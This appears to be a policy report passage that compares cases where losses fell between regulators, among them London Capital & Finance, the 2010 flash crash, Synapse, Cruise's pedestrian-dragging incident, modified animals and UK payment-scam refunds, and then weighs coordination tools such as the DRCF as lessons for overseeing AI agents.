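Losses that fell between regulators have a much longer record in financial products than in AI agents. A British bond seller, an American stock market crash and an American payments company each exposed a boundary between regulators' remits. Only the crash involved automated decisions, but all three cases show how long it takes to find out what happened, compensate people and change the rules.

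### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold the British public "mini-bonds", which investors cannot sell on, and said it would lend the money to small and medium-sized companies. LCF offered interest of up to 8% and had 11,625 investors, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling* (2021).

The FCA authorised LCF in 2016 for work such as advising companies on raising finance. LCF needed no authorisation to issue its own mini-bonds, so its main business was outside the perimeter. It could truthfully advertise that the FCA had authorised it, even though the authorisation did not cover the bonds. But the FCA did regulate LCF's advertisements for the bonds, and it had general powers over LCF as an authorised firm. The tax authority, HMRC, was also involved, because LCF sold many of the bonds in tax-free savings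 accounts (ISAs).

In December 2018 the FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its promotional material because of how it was marketing the bonds. LCF entered administration, a form of insolvency, on 30 January 2019. The High Court found in 2024 that LCF had operated as a Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones.

A financial adviser wrote to the FCA in 2015 to warn it about LCF, and worried members of the public later telephoned. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, investigated the FCA's conduct and reported in December 2020 that staff had failed to pass on allegations of fraud and had wrongly reassured some callers. The FCA had also made LCF correct misleading advertisements several times without considering what the repeated breaches suggested about the company. Supervisors had concentrated on LCF's small regulated business and paid little attention to the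 bonds.

Gloster concluded that bondholders were "entitled to expect, and receive, more protection", as FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation* reports. She thought it at least possible that better regulation would have stopped LCF from raising as much money as it did, according to Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report*. In its *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, the FCA apologised and accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it. Gloster made four more to the Treasury, including one to deal with a gap between the FCA's and HMRC's responsibilities for ISAs.

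Investors had put about £237 million into London Capital & Finance (LCF), according to the government's *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision*. Whether they got money back depended at first on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of failed authorised firms but could help only where LCF had carried on a regulated activity. The scheme paid £57.6 million to 2,871 people, mostly because LCF's staff had given them advice that legally counted as regulated. Someone who bought the same bond after reading LCF's website usually had no claim.

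The government then set up a separate scheme for the rest. It offered them 80% of what they had invested, with a maximum payment of £68,000, and expected to pay about £120 million to around 8,800 people. Parliament had to pass an Act to fund this, which it did in October 2021, almost three years after LCF collapsed. The government described the case as exceptional, so it gives little reason to expect that taxpayers will cover similar losses in future.

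Changing the rules took longer than arranging compensation. The FCA banned firms from marketing the riskiest mini-bonds to ordinary investors in January 2020 and made the ban permanent a year later. *Independent investigation into the failure of London Capital and Finance* records that the government consulted in 2021 on regulating the issue of mini-bonds. New rules on public offers of securities, which cover mini-bonds, took full effect in January 2026, almost seven years after the collapse. Companies must now generally use an FCA-regulated platform to raise more than £5 million from the public in this way.

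The gap left by the division of remits was only part of the cause. The FCA also failed to supervise LCF properly. It had the power to question LCF's managers, inspect its books and stop its advertisements, and it eventually did stop the advertisements. A wider perimeter would have given the FCA more reason to look at the bonds, but it already had enough information to be suspicious.

The failed product in the savings-and-bills case could easily be a bond like LCF's. But the FCA has not authorised the maker of the subscriber's tool, so it would start with less power over that company than it had over LCF. The closer comparison is with an authorised payment firm that also offers a general-purpose agent. Its customers might assume that the FCA had approved everything the agent did, while the FCA's supervisors looked only at the payments. Extending the perimeter to more AI companies would not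 prevent that mistake.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the United States, the CFTC regulates futures and the SEC regulates shares, even when a future's price depends on those shares. The E-Mini, a future traded in Chicago, follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Many firms trade E-Minis and shares together, so a sudden fall in one market can spread to the other within seconds.

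On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The two agencies' staff reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

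High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the program followed its instruction about volume and sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

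The Chicago exchange's safeguards then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Shares, however, kept trading. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy them had switched off their systems because prices were moving so strangely, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The rule for halting the whole stock market applied only once prices had fallen by 10%, and they never fell quite that far.

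No regulator could see the full sequence at the time. The CFTC and SEC staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after twelve days, but the joint report took almost five months. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, a paper for the campaign group Better Markets, blames the delay largely on the SEC's lack of tools and data. The joint report also missed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, though how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

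The flash crash of May 6, 2010 erased almost $1 trillion of stock market value, though most of it returned within the hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those just before the crash. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss, because her trade fell short of that threshold.

The quickest repair, which the SEC approved in June 2010, took five weeks. It paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% in five minutes. The SEC and the exchanges took far longer to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that lets regulators follow an order across firms and exchanges. The dates come from the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) and *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

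| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail |
| 18 July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule requiring it |
| 15 November 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
| January 2017 | The exchanges choose a company to build the system |
| February 2019 | They replace it with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator |
| 15 July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the system is fully in place |

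The proposal came only 20 days after the crash, so the SEC had probably been working on it already. Completing the system took another 14 years. Part of the difficulty was that the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to design, pay for and run the database together, although many of them compete with one another. FINRA complained that four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

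The system also grew much larger than planned. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In 2016, the SEC estimated annual running costs of about $55.8 million. The 2025 budget was initially more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget was about $156 million after cuts.

Privacy was also a problem. The Federal Register's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains that the SEC wanted a unique code for each customer so that regulators could reliably identify who was behind an order. Critics objected to one database holding so many investors' personal details. After several years of exemptions, the SEC permanently removed customers' names, addresses and years of birth from the requirements in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code, but they have to ask brokers separately for that customer's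 identity.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and fund it with money from Congress, aiming to save more than $100 million a year (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). It would take control from 29 exchanges and associations (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). Firms would still have to report much the same information. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, so how the audit trail will be run is still unsettled more than 16 years after the crash.

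The audit trail, the most ambitious repair, improved the SEC's evidence but doesn't cover futures. It follows orders for shares and exchange-listed options, which the SEC oversees, while the selling program described in the joint report traded E-Mini futures, which the CFTC oversees. An investigator tracing a similar crash today would still have to combine records from both regulators' markets.

The flash crash resembles an agent failure in two ways. The selling program acted within its instructions, just as an agent told to "cut my bills" might do so in a way its user never imagined. And much of the damage came from automated systems reacting to one another, so examining a single firm would not have explained it. In the audit trail, each firm that handles an order gives it an identifier, and the database links these identifiers into one history. A similar method could connect the records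 of a shopping agent, a comparison service and a seller.

But regulators had advantages in 2010 that they lack with agents. The SEC could order every exchange and broker to report because they must all register before they can trade. No authority has a list of everyone who runs an AI agent. Both markets also had an operator that could stop trading and a regulator with clear legal power over that operator. The regulators in 2010 mainly lacked evidence, whereas a financial regulator dealing with an agent may also lack power over its maker.

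### Synapse

Synapse Financial Technologies was an American company that connected financial apps to banks. A customer opened an account in an app such as Yotta, Synapse passed on her instructions, and one of several banks held her money. Much of the money was in pooled accounts, each held for the benefit of many customers, and the banks relied on Synapse's records to determine how much belonged to each customer.

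Different federal agencies supervised the banks, but none supervised the whole arrangement. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises some banks. The amounts in the table are the pooled funds that the three main banks held on 24 May 2024, as the court-appointed Chapter 11 Trustee (2024) reported them.

| Bank | Pooled customer funds | Main federal supervisor |
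|---|---|---|
| AMG National Trust | $110.3 million | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |
| Lineage Bank | $61.8 million | FDIC |
| Evolve Bank & Trust | $46.9 million | Federal Reserve |

Synapse also owned a brokerage, which the SEC and FINRA regulated. In late 2023 Synapse moved many customers' money into a programme run by that brokerage. Customers still saw the same balance in the same app, but different rules now applied to part of the service.

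Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. A sale of the business collapsed in May after a dispute over a settlement with Evolve, and tens of thousands of people lost access to their accounts. The trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, then found that the banks held less than Synapse's records showed they owed. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* reports an estimated shortfall of $65 million to $96 million.

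Bank regulators had already seen weaknesses in parts of the arrangement. Federal Reserve examiners found in 2023 that Evolve was poorly managing the risks of its partnerships with financial technology companies. In January 2024, the FDIC reached an agreement with Lineage that required better control of similar partnerships. But each regulator was examining its own bank, and finding the shortfall would have required comparing Synapse's records with those of all the banks.

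That comparison was still difficult after the bankruptcy. PYMNTS's *Synapse Hearing Highlights Frustration With Banking-as-a-Service Complexities* reported in June 2024 that McWilliams had no money for a forensic accountant. Evolve Bank & Trust hired its own consultants and concluded that Synapse's records were wrong. Evolve complained in its *Evolve Update on Synapse Reconciliation* that none of the other banks had agreed to share the data needed to work out who held the missing money. Evolve had an obvious interest in blaming the others, but the obstacle it described was real. McWilliams could ask the banks to cooperate but had few means of making them.

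The shortfall was in the pooled accounts, where only Synapse's records showed how much belonged to each customer. The trustee knew of no reported shortfall in the ordinary deposit accounts that some customers had at the same banks. Yotta said 13,725 of its customers had been offered a total of $11.8 million for deposits of $64.9 million.

Many of the apps had advertised deposit insurance, but it did not help. The FDIC said its insurance covers the failure of a bank, and no bank had failed. The Federal Reserve issued an order against Evolve in June 2024 but said the order was independent of the Synapse bankruptcy. In July, the three federal bank regulators reminded banks that using an outside company does not reduce their duties. In September, the FDIC proposed that banks keep accurate records of who owns the money in pooled accounts and check them daily. These were sensible steps for bank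 regulators, but they did not recover the missing money.

The CFPB acted against Synapse in August 2025, alleging that the company had broken consumer finance law by failing to keep adequate records. It settled the case for a penalty of $1 so that Synapse's customers would be eligible for payments from a fund that the bureau fills with penalties from other companies. The bureau therefore had a way to compensate customers, but it used it more than a year after they had lost their money.

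By December 2024 the banks had paid out the great majority of the customer funds they held, according to the Chapter 11 Trustee. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* quotes McWilliams as reporting that the "exact amounts and sources" of the money no bank acknowledged holding had not been clearly established. Lineage agreed to another FDIC order on 24 June 2026, but the requirements listed in PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) cover areas such as its capital, loans and business plan, not repayments to Synapse's customers.

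Of the three cases, Synapse most resembles an agent that works across several firms. Its customers, like the subscriber in the savings-and-bills case, dealt with one product and had little reason to know which companies were behind it. The case shows that the records needed to explain a loss can be useless even when everyone agrees they matter. Synapse's were useless because nobody had checked them against the banks' records while the company was still running.

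The comparison is weaker on money and contracts. An AI agent usually gives instructions about a customer's money without holding it or keeping the only record of who owns it, so if the agent's maker went bankrupt, her savings would still be in her bank. Synapse had contracts with its banks, which gave bank supervisors an indirect way to demand better records. Supervisors lack that influence over a general-purpose tool that a customer connects to her account herself.

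## What happened with self-driving cars, modified animals and payment scams?

Outside investment products, governments have found other ways to handle responsibilities split between regulators. California expanded what driverless taxi operators must report after one of the taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. American agencies regulated genetically modified animals under laws that Congress had written for drugs and pesticides. In Britain, a regulator made payment firms refund people who lost money from their bank accounts to scams that began on websites and phones.

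### Cruise and the collision video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The other driver had caused the accident, but Cruise was responsible for the dragging, which raised the most serious doubts about the safety of its cars.

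Three regulators needed to know about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits to test and operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued permits to carry passengers in them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, collected crash reports and investigated defects. Cruise briefed all three the next day, along with several city agencies, but the agencies did not all learn the same things.

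| Body | What it learned on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | On a video call, the part showing the dragging did not play | 3 October |
| DMV | By its own account, it saw footage that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| CPUC | Cruise described the collision by telephone and left out the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | They watched the full video several times | Cruise played it to them on 3 October |

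The city officials understood the video best, but they had no power over Cruise's permits. One asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. The California DMV found out only when it spoke to another government agency, according to its suspension order (2023). The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) records that the commission learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed. Conversations between officials therefore did more than any reporting rule to expose the omission.

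The reporting rules also had a weakness. Since 2020 the CPUC had required driverless taxi companies to send it copies of all the reports that DMV rules demanded. But those rules did not require crash reports from cars operating under a deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The car in this collision had such a permit, so Cruise may not have had to write a crash report for the DMV or send a copy to the CPUC. Both agencies nevertheless held that Cruise had owed them a full account.

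NHTSA had a clearer rule and received the video first, but the written reports it received were still incomplete at first. NHTSA's *Consent Order* states that Cruise omitted the dragging from its reports of 3 and 11 October and first included it in a report on 3 November.

Whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging is disputed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors and found no intention to mislead, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings. It concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had connection problems in several meetings, and that they had wrongly expected the video to "speak for itself". The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal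 charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. That admission weakens the firm's conclusion, at least about the written reports.

The regulators penalised Cruise at very different speeds. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company had withheld the full facts. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum, but the CPUC's earlier ruling had cited a law that allows up to $100,000 for each offence. The CPUC also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging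 Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). NHTSA obtained a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine that November.

These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that SFist reports Cruise paid the pedestrian. The suspension did Cruise far more damage than the penalties. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) shows that the agency closed its safety investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had recalled the software in 950 vehicles and stopped operating.

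### What California changed

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, almost 31 months after the collision. Companies must now send the DMV crash data in the federal government's format, whichever permit a car has. This requirement will continue even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement. Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in traffic and someone has to retrieve it. The DMV had previously heard about such cases through social media and the news.

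The DMV also gained milder sanctions. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It can now order such a cut, or limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars operate. A regulator with only drastic sanctions may wait too long to use them, so this change could matter as much as the extra data.

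Since 1 July 2026, the police have also been able to give a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must pass the notice to the DMV, but the police need not send the DMV a copy, according to the Assembly's paper. The rules set no specific penalty for the violation. California has therefore kept the arrangement that failed in 2023, in which a regulator depends on the company to report what another public body already knows.

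The new rules also leave the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA with separate powers. That may be tolerable for driverless cars because their operators, like stock exchanges, need permission to do business, which the makers of most AI agents do not. The regulators always knew whom to ask for the video, and the DMV could take the cars off the road while it waited for answers.

### How modified animals became drugs and pesticides

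In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the field among existing agencies instead of creating a new regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture took plant pests and some animal products, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and certain microorganisms. Its premise was that a product's characteristics and use mattered more than the technique used to make it, so existing laws would mostly be enough.

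This was quick and cheap, and it let each agency use its existing expertise. But Congress had not written those laws with modified animals in mind. An ornamental fish is not food, a plant pest or a pesticide. The FDA's best claim to regulate a modified one came from the legal definition of a drug, which includes articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. On that reading, the DNA that a company inserts into a fish is a new animal drug, and the company needs approval before it sells the fish.

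GloFish, zebrafish with an added gene that makes them fluoresce, were the first test case involving a pet. A Texas company, Yorktown Technologies, planned to sell them in American aquarium shops. On 9 December 2003 the FDA declined to regulate them, so the company could sell them without federal approval. Practical Fishkeeping's *FDA will not regulate GM fish* quotes the agency's reasons, which were that people do not eat tropical aquarium fish and that there was no evidence GloFish threatened the environment more than ordinary zebrafish did.

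The FDA's statement on GloFish was three sentences long, according to The Seattle Times' *GloFish makes waves in gene pool, raising questions about ethics, safety* (2004), although the company's head, Alan Blake, called the review thorough. The decision was defensible because zebrafish are tropical and had been sold for decades without establishing themselves across American rivers. But the FDA had not said how it would treat the next modified pet. The Seattle Times reported that a shop near Chicago was already selling another modified fish, a green-glowing medaka, which no US regulator had reviewed.

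The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, sued to make the FDA use its authority over GloFish, a genetically engineered fish. In *CFS Sues FDA to Regulate Genetically Engineered GloFish*, the group warned that inaction would set a precedent for all modified animals. A federal court dismissed the case in 2006 because courts generally cannot review the FDA's choice not to enforce the law. People who think a regulator was wrong not to act may therefore be unable to get a court to examine the decision.

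GloFish fell into an inaction gap more than a coverage gap, since the FDA plausibly had the legal power to regulate them and chose not to use it. California filled the gap within its borders by requiring a permit to import or possess a modified fish, with a public hearing on each application, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural division. The state's Fish and Game Commission refused to allow GloFish in December 2003, and they stayed off sale there for more than a decade.

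The FDA did not publish general guidance on modified animals until 2009, 23 years after the framework. It confirmed that it regarded the inserted DNA as a drug but would not require approval for every low-risk animal. Under the same law, a fast-growing salmon intended as food did need approval. Its developer first approached the FDA in the 1990s and received approval in 2015.

The environmental question about GloFish is not fully settled. Pew's *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals* describes the concern that modified organisms could pass new traits to wild relatives or disrupt ecosystems. In 2022 researchers in Brazil reported that glowing zebrafish that had apparently escaped from fish farms were breeding in local streams. The researchers had not shown that the fish were doing serious damage, but the FDA's short statement had considered only conditions in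 the United States.

### Moving mosquitoes to another agency

The law was a worse fit for modified mosquitoes. Oxitec, a British company, had developed male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their offspring, to shrink the population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The FDA treated the gene as an animal drug. Such drugs normally have to be safe and effective for the animal that receives them, which is an odd standard for a gene meant to kill that animal's offspring.

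In August 2016 the FDA concluded that a proposed trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys would have no significant environmental impact. But in January 2017 it proposed that the EPA regulate such mosquitoes instead, and it made the change final that October. The change required no new statute. The FDA issued guidance explaining that a product intended to control a mosquito population worked as a pesticide and so was not a drug.

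The boundary now depends on what the product is meant to do. The EPA regulates a mosquito if its maker intends it to reduce the mosquito population. If the maker intends it to stop mosquitoes from carrying a virus, the FDA may still be responsible. This is clearer than before, but it gives a company some influence over which agency reviews its product, because the company chooses what to claim about it.

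The transfer to the EPA, a better-suited agency, settled who would decide but did not bring an immediate decision. The EPA still had to assess the product, and local residents still disagreed about whether they wanted it. The EPA approved trials of a newer Oxitec mosquito in May 2020, and the first releases in Florida followed in 2021.

### Refunds for payment scams

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. The victim might see a false advertisement on a social network, take a call from someone claiming to work for the victim's bank, and then transfer their savings. Ofcom regulates the social network and the phone company, and financial regulators oversee the banks. Because the victim authorised the payment, the ordinary rule on unauthorised payments did not entitle them to a refund.

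The consumer group Which? formally complained about this to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) in 2016. Several large banks adopted a voluntary refund code in 2019, but they applied it unevenly, and many payment firms never joined. Parliament told the PSR in 2023 to make refunds compulsory, and the rule took effect on 7 October 2024.

The victim claims from the firm that sent her money. It must normally refund her within five business days, although it can take up to 35 if it needs more information. The firm that received the money then pays half, which gives it a reason to look for criminals' accounts. Previously, those accounts cost it little. A firm can deduct up to £100 from a claim and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability left her less able to protect herself.

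The PSR had planned to cap refunds at £415,000 but cut the cap to £85,000 shortly before the rule began, after payment firms warned about the cost. Only 411 of more than 250,000 scam cases in 2023 involved more than £85,000, so the lower cap affects few people, though they are the victims with the largest losses.

According to the PSR, firms refunded £112 million in the rule's first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in claims that the rule covered. That percentage excludes scams outside the rule, which applies only to bank transfers within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and small charities. Card payments, transfers abroad and money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency accounts before sending it to the criminal are not covered.

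The evidence that the rule prevents scams is weaker than the evidence that it gets victims refunded. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded £451 million of losses to these scams in 2024, only 2% less than the year before, though the number of cases fell by 20%. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. The rule may still have helped, since losses might have been higher without it.

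### The banks' objection

Banks object that they pay refunds for scams that other companies let through. UK Finance found that 70% of scam cases in 2024 began online and accounted for 29% of losses. Another 16% began by phone or text but accounted for 36% of losses. Social networks can earn money from fraudulent advertisements, yet neither they nor phone companies contribute to the refunds.

The objection is partly fair. The PSR could not charge those companies because its remit covers only payment systems. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a platform that fails in its duties to deal with fraud, but the fine does not reimburse the bank or the victim. The companies best placed to remove a false advertisement therefore have less financial reason to do so than if they shared the loss.

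Still, the banks' argument supports adding other companies to the scheme rather than taking refunds away. A payment firm is the last business that can stop the money, and the victim knows which firm to contact. If victims first had to prove whether an advertisement, a phone call or a bank's poor checks caused their loss, many claims would fail. The EU has tried to keep claims simple while spreading the cost. Under a provisional deal from November 2025, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up can owe money to the payment firm that refunded the victim.

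### Speed, cost and what remained uncovered

| Repair | Speed | Who bears most of the cost | What it left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider reporting and milder sanctions for driverless cars | Almost 31 months from the collision to the new rules | Operators | Separate regulators still depend on companies to pass on some evidence |
| Old statutes for modified animals | Nine months to move mosquitoes to the EPA, but 23 years to get general guidance on animals | Developers seeking approval | Pets that the FDA chose not to review |
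| Compulsory refunds for payment scams | Eight years from the complaint to the rule | Payment firms | Payments outside the scheme, and the platforms and phone networks where scams begin |

Reinterpreting an old statute was the fastest fix because the FDA could do it without Congress or a new database. It was also the easiest to leave incomplete. GloFish went on sale after a three-sentence decision, while salmon waited about two decades for approval under the same law. Reinterpretation suits a product that clearly belongs with another agency, as the mosquitoes did, but it cannot create a power that neither agency has.

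California's reporting rules help explain why a machine failed, but they do little for the person it injures, who still has to settle with the company or sue. Under Britain's refund rules, a victim can recover her money before anyone has worked out how the scam passed through three industries. That makes a refund rule attractive for losses caused by agents, but it works only if there is always a solvent firm that a regulator can order to pay.

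## How do regulators coordinate, and does it work?

Regulators can work together without a new law, and most already do. The average US law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, and agencies make most of their joint policy voluntarily. Coordination can stop two regulators from duplicating a case or each leaving it to the other, but it helps much less when neither has the power the case requires.

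### What each tool can compel

The table runs roughly from the weakest tool to the strongest.

| Tool | How it works | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Informal forum | Officials meet, compare plans and publish joint papers | Nothing |
| Memorandum of understanding | Regulators write down who will do what | Usually nothing that a court would enforce |
| Legal permission to share information | A statute lets one regulator pass confidential material to another | Usually nothing, because the regulator may still refuse |
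| Duty to consult | A regulator must ask another for its views before acting | A discussion or, in the strictest version, the other's consent |
| Joint rules | Two or more regulators adopt the same text | Compliance by firms that they already have power over |
| Joint investigation | Regulators share a team and evidence | Whatever each could compel alone |

Informal contact between regulators takes little effort and can last for decades. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several US departments who had met regularly over lunch for 25 years to exchange information. California's DMV also learned about the missing part of Cruise's video through a conversation between officials. But nobody has to attend such meetings, and outsiders can rarely tell what they achieve.

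A memorandum of understanding generally isn't enforceable, though it looks like a contract. In one from 1954, the FDA and the FTC agreed that only one of them would normally take action against a company over its advertising of prescription drugs. This protects the company from two cases about the same advertisement, but doesn't guarantee that either agency will bring one.

Even a detailed agreement between agencies can fail. In 2005 Congress told the US Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but applicants still had to go from agency to agency. The agencies signed a new memorandum in 2009, with different lead agencies, deadlines and a single set of records. The number of agreements is also a poor guide to how well agencies coordinate. Freeman and Rossi cite a count of 71 agreements among the agencies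 responsible for American food safety, a system that congressional auditors had criticised for "ineffective coordination".

Regulators often need legal permission to share evidence, because they can compel companies to hand over trade secrets and personal data. In Britain, it can be a crime for staff at the CMA or the FCA to disclose confidential information unless a statutory exception, or "gateway", applies. A gateway usually allows disclosure without requiring it, so a regulator that holds an AI agent's logs may be free to withhold them from other regulators.

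Duties to consult vary more than any other tool. Freeman and Rossi give American examples of increasing strictness:

- The EPA may consult other agencies when it registers a pesticide.
- Before it makes pesticide rules, it must ask the Secretary of Agriculture for comments and publish its reply to any that arrive within 30 days.
- The federal energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless it finds that they conflict with the law.
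- The Interior Department needs the EPA's consent for rules on waste from coal mines.

The last of these gives the EPA a veto, which ensures that the Interior Department takes the EPA's views seriously but can also block a rule.

Joint rules bind companies, and regulators cannot quietly abandon them. In 2010 the EPA and NHTSA issued matching standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, so manufacturers did not have to design cars to inconsistent federal requirements. However, only NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of meeting its standard. Joint rules are also uncommon, making up 139 of the 3,572 rules US agencies issued in 2010.

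Joint investigations also don't give a regulator powers it lacks. In 2024 the ICO and Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating a data breach at 23andMe, a genetic testing company. They reached joint findings a year later, and the ICO fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian commissioner had no power to impose a fine.

### Britain's voluntary forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the DRCF in 2020, and the FCA became a full member in 2021. The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) require the heads of the four regulators to agree unanimously on its plans and policies. Even then, their decisions "cannot direct or compel" a member. The members split the costs equally, and any can leave after giving notice.

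The DRCF has no legal personality, so it cannot open an investigation, demand an agent's logs, order a refund or receive evidence in its own right. Its *Call for Views* (2025) on agents explained that the law would treat each response as a submission to all four regulators, so all four at least received the same information.

The best evidence of how well the DRCF's members work together comes from the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It gave companies free, informal advice on new products that concerned at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the results.

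| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full responses | 9 |
| Partial assistance | 11 |
| Anonymised case studies published | 8 |
| Time taken for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days, against a target of 8 weeks |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1.27 million |

The fastest response missed the target by more than five weeks, and the slowest took three times as long as planned. Each response had a lead regulator, but every regulator involved had to approve the text through its own procedures. The regulators differed in how much risk they would accept, and some were still writing their own guidance on the subject. Companies also needed help working out what to ask. The DRCF acknowledges that the regulators' responses were not yet fully cohesive.

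The pilot cost about £63,000 for each company it helped, though that money also paid for publicity, an evaluation and case studies that other companies could use. Even so, the pilot was small for its cost, and a company about to launch a product might not be able to wait five months for an answer.

The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the pilot. Companies said they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one made the UK a priority market after getting advice. The evaluators recommended continuing the service on a modestly larger scale, alongside other kinds of support. Their evidence came from interviews, documents and feedback, so it shows that users valued the advice but doesn't show what they would have done without it.

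The pilot also tested coordination only in advising businesses, such as a retailer asking which rules applied to its shopping assistant. Customers who had lost money through that assistant could not use the hub to find out which regulator would help them. The regulators did not have to share confidential evidence about a suspected breach or agree on who would bring a case, where differences over budgets and priorities would matter most.

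The DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, in October 2025 and chose agents as its first subject. This time it began by collecting information through written submissions, a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. It did not plan to answer questions raised in the submissions. According to the DRCF, companies asked for consistent regulation and common standards across everything a user does with an agent. The forum's 2026–27 plan includes a review of regulatory measures for managing AI risks (DRCF, 2026). These activities may help regulators notice problems sooner, but they do not provide a procedure for dealing with a particular failure.

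Britain has stronger tools for coordination outside the DRCF. Ofcom must consult the ICO when it prepares codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. In competition law, the FCA and Ofcom share the CMA's enforcement powers within their sectors. They must agree with the CMA on which of them will take a case, and the CMA can decide if they fail to agree. This works because any of them could bring the case, so it would not suit the parallel investigations of Grok, in which Ofcom and the ICO were enforcing different laws.

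### Binding votes in the European Union

The EU has both advisory bodies and bodies that can overrule a national regulator. The AI Board, which the AI Act created, is advisory. It has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The board shares expertise, helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and issues opinions and recommendations. It cannot take over a case or order an authority to open one.

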